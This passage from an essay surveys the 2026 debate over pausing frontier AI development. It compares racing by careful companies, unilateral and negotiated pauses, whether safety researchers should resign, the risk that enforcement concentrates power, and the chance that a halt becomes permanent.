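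Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks it amounts to the cruder belief that the good side should speed up to beat the bad side. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because if every company thinks of itself as the careful one, they all accelerate, and each can give the same reason.

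*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he has always put a mutual pause first. He denies that people who fail to negotiate one should then surrender. He compares the situation to war, which he considers evil, though he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He also supports a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons but would not want one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

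Pace answers with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too. The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the careful party adds to the danger. Ukraine's weapons are unlikely to destroy Ukraine by accident, but a careful company's superintelligence might destroy everyone, including the company. Alexander's comparisons therefore work only if careful companies are much less likely to lose control than other companies.

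Plan C also requires a lead long enough for useful safety research. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is following this sort of plan and expects its lead to be less than a month. Under Gan's assumptions, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would remove about 21% of later hazard in one month and 76% in six. More capable AI might do the research much faster, as supporters of Plan C hope, but the company would still be relying on a few weeks of work by its most dangerous model.

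Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. Decker argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, and that a company can sustain them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker, whose post was sponsored by an AI company, also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, careful companies have time to extend their lead, but governments also have more time to negotiate.

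### A stop that ends if nobody follows

Alexander argues against a company stopping regardless of what its rivals do. Geoffrey Irving, who led early work on training language models from human feedback, defends a more limited pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others do not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own projects and teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It could then adapt the definition as others joined.

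This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and customers and can still take part in Plan C. But stopping would still reduce its lead. In the example of a rival 30 points behind, the gap would shrink by about 12 points in the first three months, since copying is fastest while the gap is wide. A short trial would therefore lose more of the lead than the 12 months needed for full catch-up might suggest.

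Irving argues that promising to pause only if rivals do is no easier for a company than promising to pause regardless, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that has already stopped gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

The AI Futures Project proposes a similar approach for the United States. Lifland writes that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

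By Gan's figures, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a joint one, so the United States would gain something even if the talks failed. But it would finish the year with no lead and then have to race against an equal. Setting a shorter deadline for the talks or continuing a little capability research would be safer. The plan also assumes that a pause would make China more willing to negotiate, but Chinese leaders might instead see a chance to get ahead.

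### Whether safety researchers should leave

As Alexander describes SURA, its supporters want even people who work on safety at the leading companies to quit, no matter what their role is or how much better their employer is than its competitors. He fears that the most careful people would leave the companies to the least careful.

Mowshowitz thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm clearly make a difference. Pace imagines someone at an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than those at a rival already building one. Pace asks whether that person should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

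Employees can raise the alarm without resigning. Some have signed a public appeal for tools to slow AI, and insiders have told reporters about the dangers of unreleased models. Staff who leave lose access to new evidence of such dangers, but they are free to criticise, and nobody can use their presence to suggest that the company has its risks under control.

The case for leaving seems stronger for capability researchers, whose departure at least slows the company down. When a safety researcher leaves, the immediate effect is less safety work at the company. This matters little if managers ignore the results, but a great deal if the researcher could have persuaded them to delay a dangerous model. The researcher's next step also matters, since working for an outside tester could be more useful than staying or quitting the field.

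A whole company could make the same choice. The forum essay *a frontier ai company should shut down* argues that one frontier AI company should stop building frontier models and put all its resources into safety. The company's researchers could study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. But without new models, the company would eventually lose customers and the revenue that funds its research. Irving's version avoids part of this problem by moving some staff to products.

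### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Even if governments could enforce a halt, the means of enforcing it could be dangerous. Some opponents of a pause argue that only something like a world government could enforce one, and that it could turn into a permanent tyranny. They expect a partial pause to fail by driving research into secret laboratories and countries with looser rules, with the least careful researchers moving first.

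As algorithms improve, developers can train advanced AI on fewer chips, so inspectors enforcing a halt must watch ever smaller groups of chips. Closer monitoring helps an agreement last, but it also gives governments more power over their citizens. A halt of a few years, aimed at large data centres, therefore threatens freedom much less than one that lasts for decades.

Letting development continue could also concentrate power, as the MIRI drafters argue. According to CA23, Anthropic's strategy would end with a gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. A company able to do that would have the kind of power that critics fear in a world government. Buterin describes a related fear, that a small group in one country could decide who counts as a second-class citizen. So the concentration of power under a halt has to be compared with the concentration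 without one, and nobody has measured either.

### A pause that never ends

Another fear is that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips improve and investors spend more each year. Investment depends on momentum and confidence. A pause would destroy both, leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

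Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from restricting AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from restricting it too little.

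Grace's reply seems right about an AI winter, when investors abandon the field. A winter would delay development by years or perhaps decades, but cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of starting again. Her reply is weaker against a political ban, because a permanent inspection agency or a government that benefits from its powers might resist ending the halt even when most people wanted it to end. Fixed conditions for restarting, or a rule that the halt expires unless governments renew it, would reduce this risk.

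The risk that a halt becomes permanent can also be compared with the extinction risk it is meant to reduce. Suppose a halt reduces the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, and permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction. The halt is worth it if the chance of never restarting is below about 11%. If it reduces extinction risk only from 2% to 1%, the chance of never restarting has to be below about 1%. Whether a halt is worth the risk therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how much researchers would learn during the halt.

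Opponents of a halt sometimes combine the fear that AI development would end for good with the fear that a rival such as China would carry on and win the race. These two outcomes can't both happen. Opponents can reasonably argue that a halt would be bad whether it failed or succeeded, but they should not count the full harm of both outcomes.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Three of the main disagreements are about facts, though the evidence is poor. One is how long a lead a careful company would have over its competitors. With a year's lead, it could do useful safety work under Plan C or survive a trial pause, but three weeks would leave little time for either. Better comparisons of American and Chinese models would help to settle this, but they would have to include unreleased models.

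Another factor is the difficulty of alignment. If careful companies can solve it in a few months with the help of AI, Alexander is right that their lead should be protected. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slower development, in which case no lead is long enough and only an international agreement could provide the time. The last factor is the chance of such an agreement, which depends on the cost of inspections and on what the American and Chinese governments believe. Talks would reveal something about both, even if they failed.

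Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the company stops, a careless rival will build its AI first, and the chance will be 20%. Someone who judges actions only by their results will want the careful company to continue. Someone else may believe that nobody is allowed to impose a 10% chance of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, whatever others are about to do. Mowshowitz does not generally judge actions by such rules, but he takes this one seriously.

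Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how developers build and test their models. On this view, when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it matters as much as whether they do. If careful work could reduce the risk to one in a million, few people would call it wrong to continue. The ethical question of whether to continue is hardest for people like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who believe the risk is still high but work for a company building the technology.
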